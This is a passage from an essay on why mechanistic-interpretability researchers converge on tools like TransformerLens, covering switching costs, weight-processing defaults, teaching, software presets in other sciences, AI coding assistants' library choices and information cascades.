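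The incumbent library had in effect adopted its rival's central design choice. The two projects started with opposite approaches, but both now offer original model code under standard names, which suggests that their developers had learned something about what works. Accuracy was one reason for both, but Larson puts the problem of coverage first, and coverage is an advantage users can easily see.

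The release also shows how much existing users constrain the software's maintainers. Meyer wrote on Manifund that the beta already covered 90% of use cases, but that the team would delay the official release until it covered every use case of the old version. The finished bridge accepts the old hook names as aliases for the new ones, so `hook_resid_pre` and `hook_in` return the same numbers. The bridge did drop a few things, including the old option for spreading a model over several processors, which Larson was still working out how to replace.

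These arrangements make moving easier, but they are temporary. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the old model class, HookedTransformer, will be removed in the next major version, and Larson says the aliases may be removed too. Users can leave their code unchanged throughout the 3.x series. After that, they will have to convert it whether or not they change libraries, so switching to a competitor will take less extra work than it does now.

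### The same model with different numbers

The old loading function in TransformerLens rewrote a model's weights by default to make them easier to analyse, but the bridge in 3.0 leaves them unchanged. This can alter results even though the model behaves the same. The migration guide calls the new default the biggest behavioural change in the release.

The first of the old adjustments concerns layer normalisation, a step that keeps activations at a steady scale. It takes a list of numbers x, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, giving a standardised list x̂. It then multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another. If γ and β are the lists of these learned numbers and the next layer has weights W and bias b, that layer computes:

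W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b = (W·diag(γ)) x̂ + (b + Wβ)

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and diag(γ) is a matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The right-hand side is the folded form, in which the library replaces W with W·diag(γ) and b with b + Wβ, so it no longer has to apply γ and β separately.

A second adjustment centres the unembedding, the final layer that turns an activation into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The library subtracts the average over all tokens from the unembedding's weights and biases. This shifts every token's logit by the same amount, which doesn't change the probabilities because they depend only on the differences between logits. A third adjustment centres what the layers write into the residual stream, so that its entries average zero. This doesn't change the output of models whose layer normalisation subtracts the mean anyway.

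A toy model with two-number activations and two possible answers, "Paris" and "Rome", shows all three. Suppose the final activation is (1, 5). Its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2, so x̂ is (−1, 1). If γ is (2, 3) and β is (0, 1), the layer normalisation outputs (−2, 4). If the unembedding weights are (1, 2) for "Paris" and (2, 2) for "Rome", with no bias, the logits are 6 for "Paris" and 4 for "Rome".

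Folding changes the weights to (2, 6) and (4, 6) and gives both tokens a bias of 2, but the logits are still 6 and 4. Centring the unembedding then subtracts the averages across the two tokens, leaving weights of (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and no bias.

| | Original weights (bridge default) | Adjusted weights (old default) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the final normalisation | (1, 5) | (−2, 2) |
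| After the final normalisation | (−2, 4) | (−1, 1) |
| Logit for "Paris" | 6 | 1 |
| Logit for "Rome" | 4 | −1 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 88% | 88% |

The two versions of the model give identical answers, but analyses that interpret the internal numbers can give different results. The migration guide's example is direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each component contributed to an answer by multiplying its output by the unembedding weights. With the old default, a researcher could standardise the activation, multiply it by the difference between the weights for "Paris" and "Rome", and get 2, the true gap between the logits. The same handwritten code runs on the original weights without crashing, but it gives 1 because it leaves out γ, and a researcher could easily mistake that for a reasonable answer.

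SAEs have the same problem. Suppose an SAE feature responds to the sum of the two numbers in the residual stream. That sum is 6 for the original activation and 0 for the centred one, so the feature would be active under one default and inactive under the other. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, can fail in the same way.

Activation patching is safer than setting an attention head's output to zero. If a researcher patches a whole activation and uses one version of the weights throughout, the resulting probabilities don't depend on which version it is. Zeroing a head's output can give different probabilities for the two versions, because the old default moved a constant part of that output into a shared bias, which the ablation doesn't remove. Replacing the output with its average avoids this difference.

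Users can restore the old behaviour with one line, `enable_compatibility_mode()`, but they have to know they need it. A researcher who copies an old analysis and changes only the loading line switches conventions without deciding to. Neither default is wrong, but thousands of earlier results depend on a convention that many users probably never consciously chose.

### How TensorFlow lost research

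Switching costs and network effects aren't always decisive. Google's TensorFlow is no longer the standard framework for machine-learning research, even though it had a larger following than PyTorch in the late 2010s. Academic projects such as Caffe and Theano had come before it. KDnuggets' *OpenAI is Adopting PyTorch… They Aren’t Alone* (2020) cites the Stack Overflow developer survey from April 2019, in which 10.3% of respondents used TensorFlow and 3.3% used PyTorch or its predecessor, Torch.

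Researchers were already further along in switching to PyTorch. According to O'Reilly's *One simple graphic*, about 1,800 papers mentioned TensorFlow in the first half of 2019, and a comparable number mentioned PyTorch. PyTorch's count had grown by 194% in a year, which implies about 600 papers in the first half of 2018. A paper can mention a framework without using it, but such mentions are unlikely to explain a threefold rise in a year. OpenAI adopted PyTorch in January 2020.

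*Pytorch in 2019* (Trencseni, 2019) attributes PyTorch's success in research to its dynamic graphs, which allow fast experimentation. TensorFlow originally required users to describe the whole computation before running it. PyTorch runs each step as it reaches it, so a user can stop in the middle, print a value and change it. In a discussion of *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019*, a commenter recalled that the teaching group fast.ai had moved its research and courses to PyTorch as early as 2017.

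Researchers probably switched to PyTorch faster than other developers because they start new projects often and throw old code away. A doctoral student can write the next paper with a different library, while a company has to convert its working product. Interpretability researchers also start over often, and their programs are usually much smaller. A better library should be able to displace TransformerLens at least as quickly, if its advantage is as obvious as PyTorch's was. But none of the reasons given for choosing PyTorch was that it produced more accurate results. Researchers switched to a more convenient tool, which is evidence against permanent lock-in but not an example of convergence by judgement.

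Nobody seems to have measured how much work it took to convert research code from TensorFlow to PyTorch. In the closest study, *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) kept each framework the same and changed the hardware. They ran a sample of more than 60 functions each from PyTorch, TensorFlow and Google's newer framework JAX on GPUs, the graphics processors that most researchers use, and on TPUs, Google's own chips for machine learning.

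On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed partly or completely, compared with 3% for JAX, which Google had designed with that chip in mind. Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both the GPU and the TPU, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. Users would probably see smaller slowdowns, because the tests were very short and real training runs for a long time. The order was different on GPUs, where 8% of PyTorch functions and 22% of TensorFlow functions failed.

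These figures come from later versions of the frameworks, so they can't explain choices made in 2018. They do suggest that switching is easy only while everything around the tool stays the same. A researcher with GPUs could move to PyTorch and lose little, but the move would have been much harder for one whose laboratory had bought TPUs. Mince and colleagues also found no tendency for the most popular functions to work on more hardware, although they had expected one because developers have most reason to support those functions. For PyTorch on the TPU, the 20 most-used functions failed slightly more often than the rest of the sample, so heavy use doesn't reliably lead developers to fix what users need in order to switch.

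### When code is cheap to rewrite

AI coding agents have made conversion much cheaper since these frameworks competed. One example is Bun, a program for running JavaScript, which Anthropic bought in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used a pre-release Claude model to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervised up to 64 copies of the model for 11 days, which cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model, but the translated code is in everyday use. Willison (2026) inspected an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found signs of the Rust version.

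That comes to about 31 cents a line, so a research project with 2,000 lines of analysis code would cost around $600 at the same rate. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded that programming languages used to be a form of lock-in but increasingly are not. The same ought to apply to a library with a few dozen commonly used functions.

Interpretability developers already work this way. In April 2026 Larson was building a tool that would have Claude draft a new model's adapter from its Hugging Face identifier. By that summer, a copy of the project's change log on GitCode listed a single batch of more than 25 additions co-written by Claude Fable 5, most of them adapters for new architectures. According to the log, the wrapped model's logits matched the original's exactly for many of these.

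Both projects had a reliable way to tell whether the new code was right. Bun's test suite contained about a million checks and was written in a third language, so it could test both the old and new versions. An adapter's developers can compare its output with that of the Hugging Face model. Even so, Sumner counted 19 faults that the port introduced, mostly from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one, the Zig version performed a necessary step inside a check that always ran. The equivalent Rust check is left out of the released program, so the step was left out too.

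The adapter work turned up similar problems in TransformerLens. While adding Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, the developers found that the bridge's reconstruction of attention rotated position information in the wrong pattern for that model, which put some logits off by as much as 13.6. While adding another model, they found that the bridge's wrappers had been stuck in training mode, so models that use dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, could give different outputs for the same input. The wrapping design had removed one source of error and introduced others, much as Farrell and Simcoe's example of device drivers would suggest. The developers tested several of the largest models only on tiny stand-ins with random weights, because the real ones needed bigger machines.

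A research notebook rarely has a test suite. Its author can rerun it and compare the new results with the old ones, but some differences are legitimate. With the changed default in TransformerLens, a logit of 6 where the old notebook had 1 may be correct, while an attribution of 1 where it had 2 is a mistake. An agent can do the arithmetic in both cases, but someone who knows what the number was supposed to measure still has to spend time judging the result.

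A converted model may also run slower. In the discussion where the fast.ai comment appeared, another user reported converting a model from PyTorch to JAX, apparently correctly, but being unable to match its former performance. Making code easier to write also doesn't reduce the compute needed to retrain a large set of SAEs, or the effort needed to persuade reviewers to trust an unfamiliar tool or a group to agree on one.

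But agents reduce the need for that agreement. If a model can translate a colleague's notebook on request, it serves as a converter that nobody had to commission. In the example of the ten researchers, it would only have to preserve two-thirds of the benefit of sharing a library. Agents may also tend to use some libraries more than others, which would lead users to converge again for a different reason.

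If researchers stayed on TransformerLens because of their old code, use of the library should now fall fastest among established groups with years of notebooks, since easy conversion helps them most. Newcomers had little to convert, so their use should change less. Version 3.0 complicates this test because it gave established groups a better reason to stay in the same year that leaving became easy.

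## Tutorials, defaults and AI coding assistants

The effort of switching libraries can't explain which one newcomers to interpretability start with. Many of them probably never choose one. They take a course whose exercises use a particular library, or they ask an AI assistant for code and it imports one. Default settings spread in a similar way, because anyone who leaves a setting alone accepts the developer's choice, often without knowing there was a choice.

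### Learning a library on a course

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week course in London for people who want to do technical work on AI safety. It was already teaching mechanistic interpretability in its second round, in 2023. In the eighth round, in May and June 2026, participants spent one week on transformers and interpretability, and other weeks on reinforcement learning, model evaluations and a project of their own. ARENA lists TransformerLens among the interpretability week's topics, with superposition and sparse autoencoders, so participants learn the library while they are learning the field.

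In the TransformerLens README, Nanda points newcomers to ARENA's interpretability tutorials, describing them as "written in TransformerLens" and "full of snippets to copy". People who start with the library will probably end up at the course, which also gets those who start there using the library. Nanda also spoke to ARENA's participants in early 2026.

The course itself is small. 33 people attended ARENA 4.0 in person, 27 attended ARENA 6.0, 29 attended ARENA 7.0 and 26 completed ARENA 8.0. That makes 115 people in four of the eight rounds, so the total is probably somewhat over 200 if the other rounds were similar in size. According to ARENA's call for applicants, alumni have gone on to research fellowships such as MATS, LASR and Pivotal, and to engineering jobs at Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Some founded their own organisations.

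It is harder to tell how many ARENA graduates still do interpretability. At the end of the eighth round, six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, all secured before the course began, and another six were in hiring processes. But AI safety jobs also include evaluations and other work that needs no access to activations, so some graduates may never use TransformerLens again. ARENA's reports don't separate these jobs from interpretability jobs.

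More people probably use ARENA's material than attend its course. ARENA 8.0 drew 571 applications for about 30 places, and those who missed out can work through the same notebooks for free. Other programmes also teach from these notebooks. The Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker lists CAMBRIA, a three-week course in New York in July 2026, as based on ARENA's curriculum.

Like ARENA, *How to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, an early guide for beginners, starts from TransformerLens. It has the reader install the library in the first step and says that no knowledge of PyTorch is necessary. This helps beginners, but people who can't write a PyTorch hook can't judge whether a library's hooks are better than the alternatives. *Useful starting code for interpretability*, a list of notebooks, recommends Nanda's TransformerLens demonstration and ARENA's exercises. It also lists nnsight for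 work on Mamba, a type of language model that is not a transformer.

### How the course came to use two libraries

*How ARENA course material gets made*, by one of ARENA's main authors, describes how to create a new set of exercises. The author finds existing code, preferably a notebook that already runs, works through it until everything makes sense, and then turns the pieces into exercises. The author advises taking code from elsewhere whenever possible.

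The exercises on the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small use TransformerLens and began with Nanda's demonstration of that library. A later set, on function vectors, began with a demonstration notebook from the nnsight project and uses nnsight. (A function vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's activations, makes the model carry out a task such as naming opposites.) The author learned nnsight while writing the later set, with help from people on the project's Discord channel, and intended it to introduce both the library and the research.

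The library seems to have come with the starting notebook. This is a sensible way to write a course, but it favours developers who publish good demonstrations and answer questions quickly. Both matter to users, although they have little to do with whether a library's methods give correct results.

nnsight's arrival also shows that a course can weaken an incumbent. The function-vector exercises existed by July 2024, and since then ARENA's students have had material for both libraries. In *New ARENA material*, published shortly before March 2026, the course added exercises with a third package, circuit-tracer. This library builds attribution graphs, which map how the features in a model influence one another and its output. Students first write the whole procedure themselves, including the code that removes unimportant connections, and only then use the library. Someone who has done that knows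 much better what the package is doing than someone who has only called its functions.

### What else students learn

Students also learn which models to study, which tasks to set them and how to score the results. ARENA's participants build GPT-2 from scratch. They study induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and then repeat the analysis of how GPT-2 small chooses between "Mary" and "John". For this they use activation patching, direct logit attribution and path patching, a version of patching that follows the effect along one route through the network.

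By the end of the course, a student has working code for a small model, a task whose answer is thought to be known, and a number that measures success. Participants in the eighth round rated their confidence in identifying circuits, the groups of components behind a behaviour, at 4.3 out of 10 before the course and 7.9 afterwards. When they later have a new idea, the obvious first experiment is the one they already know how to run. Bayat Makou and colleagues used the same model and task in 2026 to demonstrate a new library. This makes sense because a tool is easier to check on a problem that others have studied closely, and the researchers may have had no contact with the course.

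But the example suits patching unusually well. The model has to produce one name, and there is one obvious wrong name to compare it with, so the score is a single subtraction. An answer several paragraphs long can't be scored so simply. Because students first see patching on this example, they can easily become overconfident about how well it will work on other problems.

### Teachers as judges

A teacher may have chosen TransformerLens because it was the best library for the job, in which case the students' use of it would reflect the teacher's judgement rather than their own. Teachers do make judgements when they design courses. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes looking for topics that researchers were actively working on, that taught both theory and coding, and that didn't need too much computing power. nnsight did well on the last criterion because it was extending the range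 of models that exercises could use.

The author left out causal tracing, a method related to patching, because it was no longer a very active area. It also seemed unsatisfying for students to implement, since they would have to follow an exact algorithm carefully and would meet few separate ideas. These are good reasons to leave a method out of a course, but we can't infer from them whether it was less accurate than the methods students learn.

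The 2026 material comes closer to teaching people to evaluate methods. In one exercise, students work out why a steering experiment failed. The researcher had tried to change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. A student who has done several exercises like this might well notice when a popular method gives a misleading result.

When students adopt a library because their teacher chose it, their choices add no evidence to the teacher's own judgement, however good the teacher is. Suppose two libraries are equally likely to be the better one, and a researcher who compares them picks the better one 60% of the time. If 200 researchers compare them independently and 120 choose library A, the odds that A is better are about 11 million to one. If one teacher compares them and 200 students adopt the teacher's choice of A, the odds are only three to two, even though A has all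 200 users. The first figure is far too high for any actual field, because real researchers read the same papers and so are never fully independent. But you can't tell from the number of users alone whether they compared the libraries themselves or followed one person's choice.

If teaching is a major cause of convergence, researchers' choices should depend on where and when they trained. People who took ARENA before it had nnsight exercises should use nnsight less than those who took it later, even for similar research. Students of a supervisor who teaches with plain PyTorch should tend to use it too. If researchers instead judge the libraries for themselves, these differences should fade as they gain experience with the alternatives.

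Some association would appear even if the course had no influence, because people apply to courses that teach what they already want to do. It would be fairer to compare people who narrowly got a place with people who narrowly missed one. But because free notebooks are available online, many who missed out will have learned the same library anyway.

### How a preset becomes a field's practice

Research software comes with default settings, which a developer might have chosen because they worked on a few test cases or because the program needed some value to run. Most users keep a default because they have no reason to prefer another value. Their papers report results at that setting, and later researchers keep it so that their results will be comparable. After a few years, only researchers who change the setting have to explain their choice.

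The best evidence that this happens comes from brain imaging. Functional MRI divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes, or voxels, and measures a signal in each. With so many voxels, chance alone will make some seem to respond to a task. Researchers often deal with this by looking for clusters of neighbouring voxels that all exceed a threshold, then testing whether a cluster is larger than chance would produce. They have to set the threshold themselves, and a lenient one gives larger clusters.

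*Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses* (Woo, Krishnan and Wager, 2014) surveyed 814 brain-imaging studies from 2010 and 2011. The strongest predictor of the threshold a study used was the default in its software. Probably few researchers picked a package because its default was lenient, since they could change the threshold in a few seconds.

### False positives in brain imaging

Two years later, *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) showed how much the setting mattered. It tested the three most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, by analysing scans of 499 healthy people at rest as though they had been performing a task. Since there was no task, any task-related activation the software reported had to be a false positive.

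The researchers drew small groups at random and ran nearly three million group analyses, varying the imaginary task, the threshold and the amount of smoothing. A significant cluster should have appeared somewhere in the brain in about 5% of the analyses, but with some combinations of settings one appeared in up to 70%.

The statistical theory behind the cluster tests relied on assumptions about how similar the noise is in neighbouring voxels, and real brain scans did not fit them. The mismatch mattered most at the lenient threshold of p = 0.01, which was FSL's default. At p = 0.001, SPM's default, the error rates were generally much closer to 5%. Two laboratories could therefore have run the same kind of test on the same scans with very different risks of a false discovery, because they used different software and kept the default thresholds.

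Eklund and colleagues also found a bug that had been in AFNI's cluster-test program for 15 years. Learning by using probably exposes many kinds of mistakes, but this one made clusters look more significant than they were without crashing the program or producing absurd numbers. Researchers who were hoping for significant clusters had little reason to investigate. They would likewise have little reason to investigate an interpretability library whose default made explanations look slightly cleaner than they should.

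The first version of the paper said that the results cast doubt on about 40,000 studies, and newspapers repeated the figure. That was roughly the entire fMRI literature, and most of those studies had not used the faulty combination of method and threshold. In August 2016 the journal published a correction that replaced the number with a vaguer phrase. Nichols estimated in a blog post that about 3,500 papers, around 9% of the total, had used cluster tests at the lenient threshold. Even those papers weren't necessarily wrong, since a strong effect would survive a stricter test. Nichols added that about 13,000 others had not corrected for multiple tests at all, which was arguably the bigger problem.

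Practice then changed, partly because developers changed the software. AFNI's team fixed the bug and added a more realistic noise model, and FSL's developers raised their default threshold to the equivalent of p = 0.001. Researchers who never read *Cluster failure* would have got the stricter threshold when they next updated FSL. Defaults therefore helped to spread the better practice, as they had spread the poor one, to people who may not have thought about either.

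### When a default decides a comparison

A default can mislead even researchers who compare the alternatives. Biologists who measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells often draw the cells as points on a flat map, with similar cells close together. t-SNE and UMAP are the two most popular methods for this. Both start from an initial arrangement of the points and improve it in small steps.

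Becht, McInnes and colleagues (2019) compared the methods on real data in *Dimensionality reduction for visualizing single-cell data using UMAP*. They concluded that UMAP better preserved global structure, meaning the positions of large groups of cells relative to each other, and produced more consistent maps from one run to the next. This looked like convergence by judgement, since biologists now had published measurements in favour of the newer method.

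Kobak and Linderman (2021) found a different explanation in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*. By default, the t-SNE programs in the comparison had started with the points in random positions, while the UMAP program had started from a rough map computed from the data. Both methods mostly move points relative to their near neighbours, so a large group that starts on the wrong side of the map tends to stay there.

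Kobak and Linderman repeated the comparison with the starting arrangements switched. With a random start, UMAP preserved global structure as poorly as t-SNE had, and with an informative start, t-SNE did as well as UMAP had. They also ran both methods on 7,000 points lying almost exactly on a circle. Both recovered the circle from an informative start but drew tangled curves from a random one. The original experiments therefore gave no evidence that the UMAP algorithm itself was better at preserving global structure.

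In a sense, the biologists who switched to UMAP still chose well, because a program with good defaults works better for people who never change the settings, whatever the merits of the underlying methods. But they would have been wrong about why their maps had improved, and t-SNE users could have had the same improvement by changing one option. The popular Python library scikit-learn has since made an informative start its default for t-SNE.

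Comparisons of interpretability methods can go wrong in the same way. A researcher might run two libraries with their default settings, find that one gives a cleaner account of a model, and credit its method, when the difference actually comes from how each library prepares the model's weights or what it substitutes for an ablated component. To rule this out, the researcher would have to run each method with the other library's settings, as Kobak and Linderman did.

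If defaults drive practice, most published experiments should use the preset that was current when the researchers installed the software, and practice should shift soon after a developer changes that preset, even without new evidence. TransformerLens 3.0 changed its default for weight processing, which provides a good opportunity to check. If researchers had deliberately chosen the old convention, most should return to it by turning on compatibility mode. But some will turn it on only to reproduce old numbers, so new projects would be better evidence.

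### Which libraries AI models choose

When a researcher asks an AI model for a program, the model usually chooses the libraries too. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) examined which libraries eight models chose. They started from a standard benchmark of Python tasks and removed any task whose description mentioned a library used in its reference solution. Each model then wrote three solutions to each of the remaining 525 tasks.

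All eight models used the same three libraries most often: NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, the usual packages for numerical work, data tables and charts. The reference solutions to 305 tasks did not use NumPy, but the models used it in responses to 192 of those tasks (63%). Some of these responses may still have been good solutions, because the reference is only one of several ways to solve a task. The prompt also told the models to use an external library, though Twist and colleagues found similar preferences when they varied that instruction.

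Each model used between 32 and 39 different libraries across all the tasks. Twist and colleagues consider this surprisingly few, given that more than 7,000 Python packages had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025. But the reference solutions used only 34 libraries, so the tasks may not have needed many more.

Twist and colleagues had each model write the initial code for five kinds of new project, 100 times per kind. For a database project, every model used the SQLAlchemy library in at least 99% of its responses. For a deep-learning project, six of the eight models used TensorFlow in at least 75% of their responses. The seventh always used Keras, which was part of TensorFlow for years, and the eighth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, always used PyTorch.

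Researchers had largely moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch before any of these models existed. The models' preference may reflect the huge number of TensorFlow tutorials and company projects still online, although Twist and colleagues did not test the cause. If so, AI assistants could keep recommending a library for years after specialists have stopped using it.

Twist and colleagues also asked the models to rank the best libraries for each project, and the rankings poorly predicted which libraries the same models used when writing code. So a model may be able to compare libraries when asked, but not do so when it writes a program. Much the same is probably true of people who learned one library on a course.

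The eight models date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and several small open models. They are far weaker than the assistants researchers now use, and in the study they had no access to documentation or an existing project.

### A feedback loop through training data

A popular library has more example code online, so language models are trained on more of it and may write code that uses the library more reliably. Users then have fewer problems with that library, choose it more often, and publish still more examples. In Arthur's terms, each existing user would increase the next user's payoff even if the two never shared any code.

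Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, looked for signs of this loop. (The Matthew effect is the tendency of the rich to get richer.) They asked five models to solve each of 3,011 programming puzzles in nine languages, for a total of 135,495 attempts, and submitted the answers to a website that checks them automatically. The languages ranged in popularity from Python to Racket, which has only about 450 repositories with more than 100 stars on GitHub. They also had coding tools running Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 build complete applications with popular and less popular combinations of frameworks.

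The models succeeded significantly more often with mainstream languages and frameworks. Many programs in the less common languages failed to compile. Gu and colleagues call the difference an "AI productivity tax" on niche technologies.

This shows that AI gives better help with more popular tools, but not that better help leads people to change tools, which the loop also requires. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of AI from advantages that popular technologies already had. The difference in AI help may also be smaller between interpretability libraries than these results suggest, because the libraries all use Python. A model that has seen little nnsight code can still write Python, and can use the documentation if it has access to it.

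TransformerLens might gain less from its popularity than the theory suggests. Most of the public code that uses it predates version 3.0, so a coding assistant that relies on its training data will probably load models with the old class, which the maintainers plan to remove. Newer libraries have fewer examples online, but fewer of those examples are outdated.

### Agents in existing projects

Coding agents, which can read a whole project, run programs and submit their own changes, seem to behave differently. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests, or proposed changes, that Claude Code, Cursor, Devin, Copilot and OpenAI's Codex submitted to 1,832 GitHub projects up to November 2025.

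The agents imported 3,988 external packages. NumPy appeared among the new imports in only 125 of the 7,190 Python pull requests. Twist and Zhang contrast this variety with the narrow range of libraries the earlier models favoured, and suggest that agents use a broader range because they have more context and freedom.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the variety is that the projects differ. Only 345 of the pull requests, or 1.3%, added a new dependency to the project's list, so in most cases the project's developers had probably already chosen the library and the agent just imported it in another place. With 1,832 projects, each with its own needs, you would expect thousands of packages even if the agents had no preferences of their own.

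Twist and Zhang point out that agents often have trouble installing packages, so the agents may have added few new ones for practical reasons rather than because they were satisfied with what they found. The 2,128 additions they did make included 1,119 different packages, which is more variety than you would expect if they strongly favoured a few. Much of that variety came from a small number of pull requests that set up entire new projects.

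These results are compatible with those for the older models. An agent working on an established project mostly keeps using the tools already there, which reinforces the founders' choices whether or not those tools lead the field. An assistant starting a new project has to choose the tools itself, so any tendency to favour particular ones can matter. Neither study included the models of late 2026, which may search the web and compare several libraries before writing any code.

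If AI assistants are causing convergence, new interpretability projects written mostly by AI should use the incumbent library more often than similar projects written by hand. The difference should be largest when the user names no library, and it should nearly disappear when an agent works on a project that already uses nnsight. An AI-written project that uses TransformerLens is not evidence of the assistant's influence if its owner asked for that library.

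### Instructions written for agents

Developers increasingly write instructions for agents to read before starting work. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, 2026) describes the usual form, a file with a name like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that explains a project's purpose, conventions and tests. Other instruction files cover a particular tool, and users can add them to an agent for any project.

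One of these files, skills.sh's *transformer-lens-interpretability*, describes TransformerLens as the "de facto standard library" for mechanistic interpretability on GPT-style models. An agent that reads this may choose the library because other people use it. The description then works almost like an instruction, and the people involved don't have to compare the libraries again.

The file lists tasks that suit TransformerLens, such as activation patching and circuit analysis, but it also recommends SAELens for sparse autoencoders and nnsight or pyvene for models that are not transformers. Whoever wrote it evidently thought about what each library is good for, so the file is not simply an advertisement. The advice on non-transformer models is already somewhat out of date, however, because TransformerLens now has experimental support for Mamba. An agent that relies on the file would miss this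 unless it also checked the TransformerLens documentation.

Courses are starting to reach agents in the same way. ARENA's new website lets users download the text of its exercises and give it to an AI model, for example when they start a project on the same topic. The interpretability exercises often use TransformerLens, so they would steer the agent towards that library much as they steer students. *New ARENA material* also recommends that more people use language models to get through the exercises faster, and complete by hand only the ones that seem worthwhile. Students who do this will save time but write less of the code that would have taught them how the library works.

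Nobody seems to have measured how much such files change an agent's choice of library. Polandra and colleagues tested a related question by having two models, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4, rebuild five small Python libraries from instruction files. They tried all 31 combinations of five kinds of instruction and found that including every kind did not reliably improve the code. GPT-5.4's versions passed all the original tests 13% of the time, and Gemma 4's never did. Agents evidently don't turn everything in an instruction file into correct code, but an instruction to use a particular library is much simpler than a description of how to rebuild one.

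A researcher could easily measure this effect by giving an agent the same patching task many times without naming a library, including the skills.sh file in half of the runs, and counting how often the agent imports TransformerLens. In a third set of runs, the file could describe nnsight as the standard instead. If the agent switched libraries whenever the description changed, its choices would reflect what it had read about popularity and would not be evidence that either library gives more accurate results.

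## Copying other users when quality is hard to judge

An AI agent may import TransformerLens because a file describes it as the standard, and people choose libraries in much the same way. A newcomer to interpretability can't easily test whether a library's methods give accurate results, but can quickly find out what experienced researchers use. Copying those researchers is a quick way to choose well if they chose carefully, but it works badly if they were mostly copying each other.

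### How two users can decide for everyone

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) modelled rational people who choose one after another and can see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. Suppose libraries A and B are equally likely to be the more accurate one, and each researcher privately runs a test that identifies the more accurate library 70% of the time. Researchers want only to pick that library and gain nothing from matching others. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they go with their own test.

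The first researcher has only their own test to go on, so their choice reveals its result. Suppose they choose A. If the second researcher's test also favours A, the second researcher chooses A too. If it favours B, the two tests cancel out, and the second researcher follows their own test and chooses B. The second choice therefore also reveals a test result.

If the first two researchers both chose A, the third knows that two tests favoured A. A third test favouring B would cancel only one of these, leaving A 70% likely to be better, so the third researcher chooses A whatever their own test found. The fourth can work this out, so they learn nothing from the third's choice and choose A for the same reason. Everyone after them does the same, which is called an information cascade.

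If the first two researchers disagree, their choices cancel out and the third starts afresh. In general, a cascade begins when one library gets two choices ahead. In each pair of researchers, the chance that both tests are right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they disagree and nothing changes. The chance that the cascade settles on the worse library is therefore:

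0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 16%

This is the same random walk as in Arthur's model, with lock-in at a lead of two, except that here nobody benefits from others using the same software. A cascade starts after three or four people on average, and the chance that none has started after ten people is about 1%.

Two tests in favour of A are about 5.4 times (0.49/0.09) as likely if A is the better library as if B is. This likelihood ratio measures how strongly the first two choices support A. It stays at 5.4 even if another thousand researchers then choose A, because they would have chosen A whatever their own tests found. If 25 researchers instead published their test results and everyone chose the library that most of the tests favoured, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

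The 16% figure depends on what people do when the evidence is balanced. In the 1992 paper, they toss a coin, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade to about 25%. The second researcher may then have chosen A because of the coin toss, so two choices of A are weaker evidence than two tests that favor A.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), contrasts this with the case where everyone can see all the earlier test results. The evidence then keeps accumulating, and people eventually settle on the right choice. Cascades also don't form if choices vary finely enough to reflect each person's evidence. Importing a library is nearly all or nothing, so later researchers can learn little from it about how confident the researcher was. They learn much more from someone who writes "we used A, although B did better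 on two of our five tests".

The basic model leaves out that researchers also learn about a library by using it. They soon find out whether its interface is awkward, but small inaccuracies are much harder to notice. Cascades therefore more plausibly explain why people believe a library's methods are accurate than why they find it convenient.

### Leaders and small shocks

Suppose everyone knows that the first researcher's test is slightly better than the others and is right 71% of the time. If the second researcher's test disagrees, they defer to the first, and so does everyone after them. The whole field is then wrong 29% of the time, compared with 16% when no test was known to be better. The first test would have to be right about 85% of the time to make the field as accurate as it was before. An early public benchmark could also make the field less accurate if it was only slightly more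 reliable than researchers' own tests.

In interpretability, Nanda was an obvious candidate for such a leader. He had worked at Anthropic, whose private tool Garcon heavily influenced TransformerLens, and he knew far more about this kind of software than most newcomers. Newcomers who deferred to his experience were being sensible, but their choices added no evidence about the software's quality beyond his own judgement.

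Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that the designers of courts have long known about this problem. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and some courts today, including those of the US Navy, use similar rules. A research group choosing a library could ask its newest members for their findings before the supervisor speaks.

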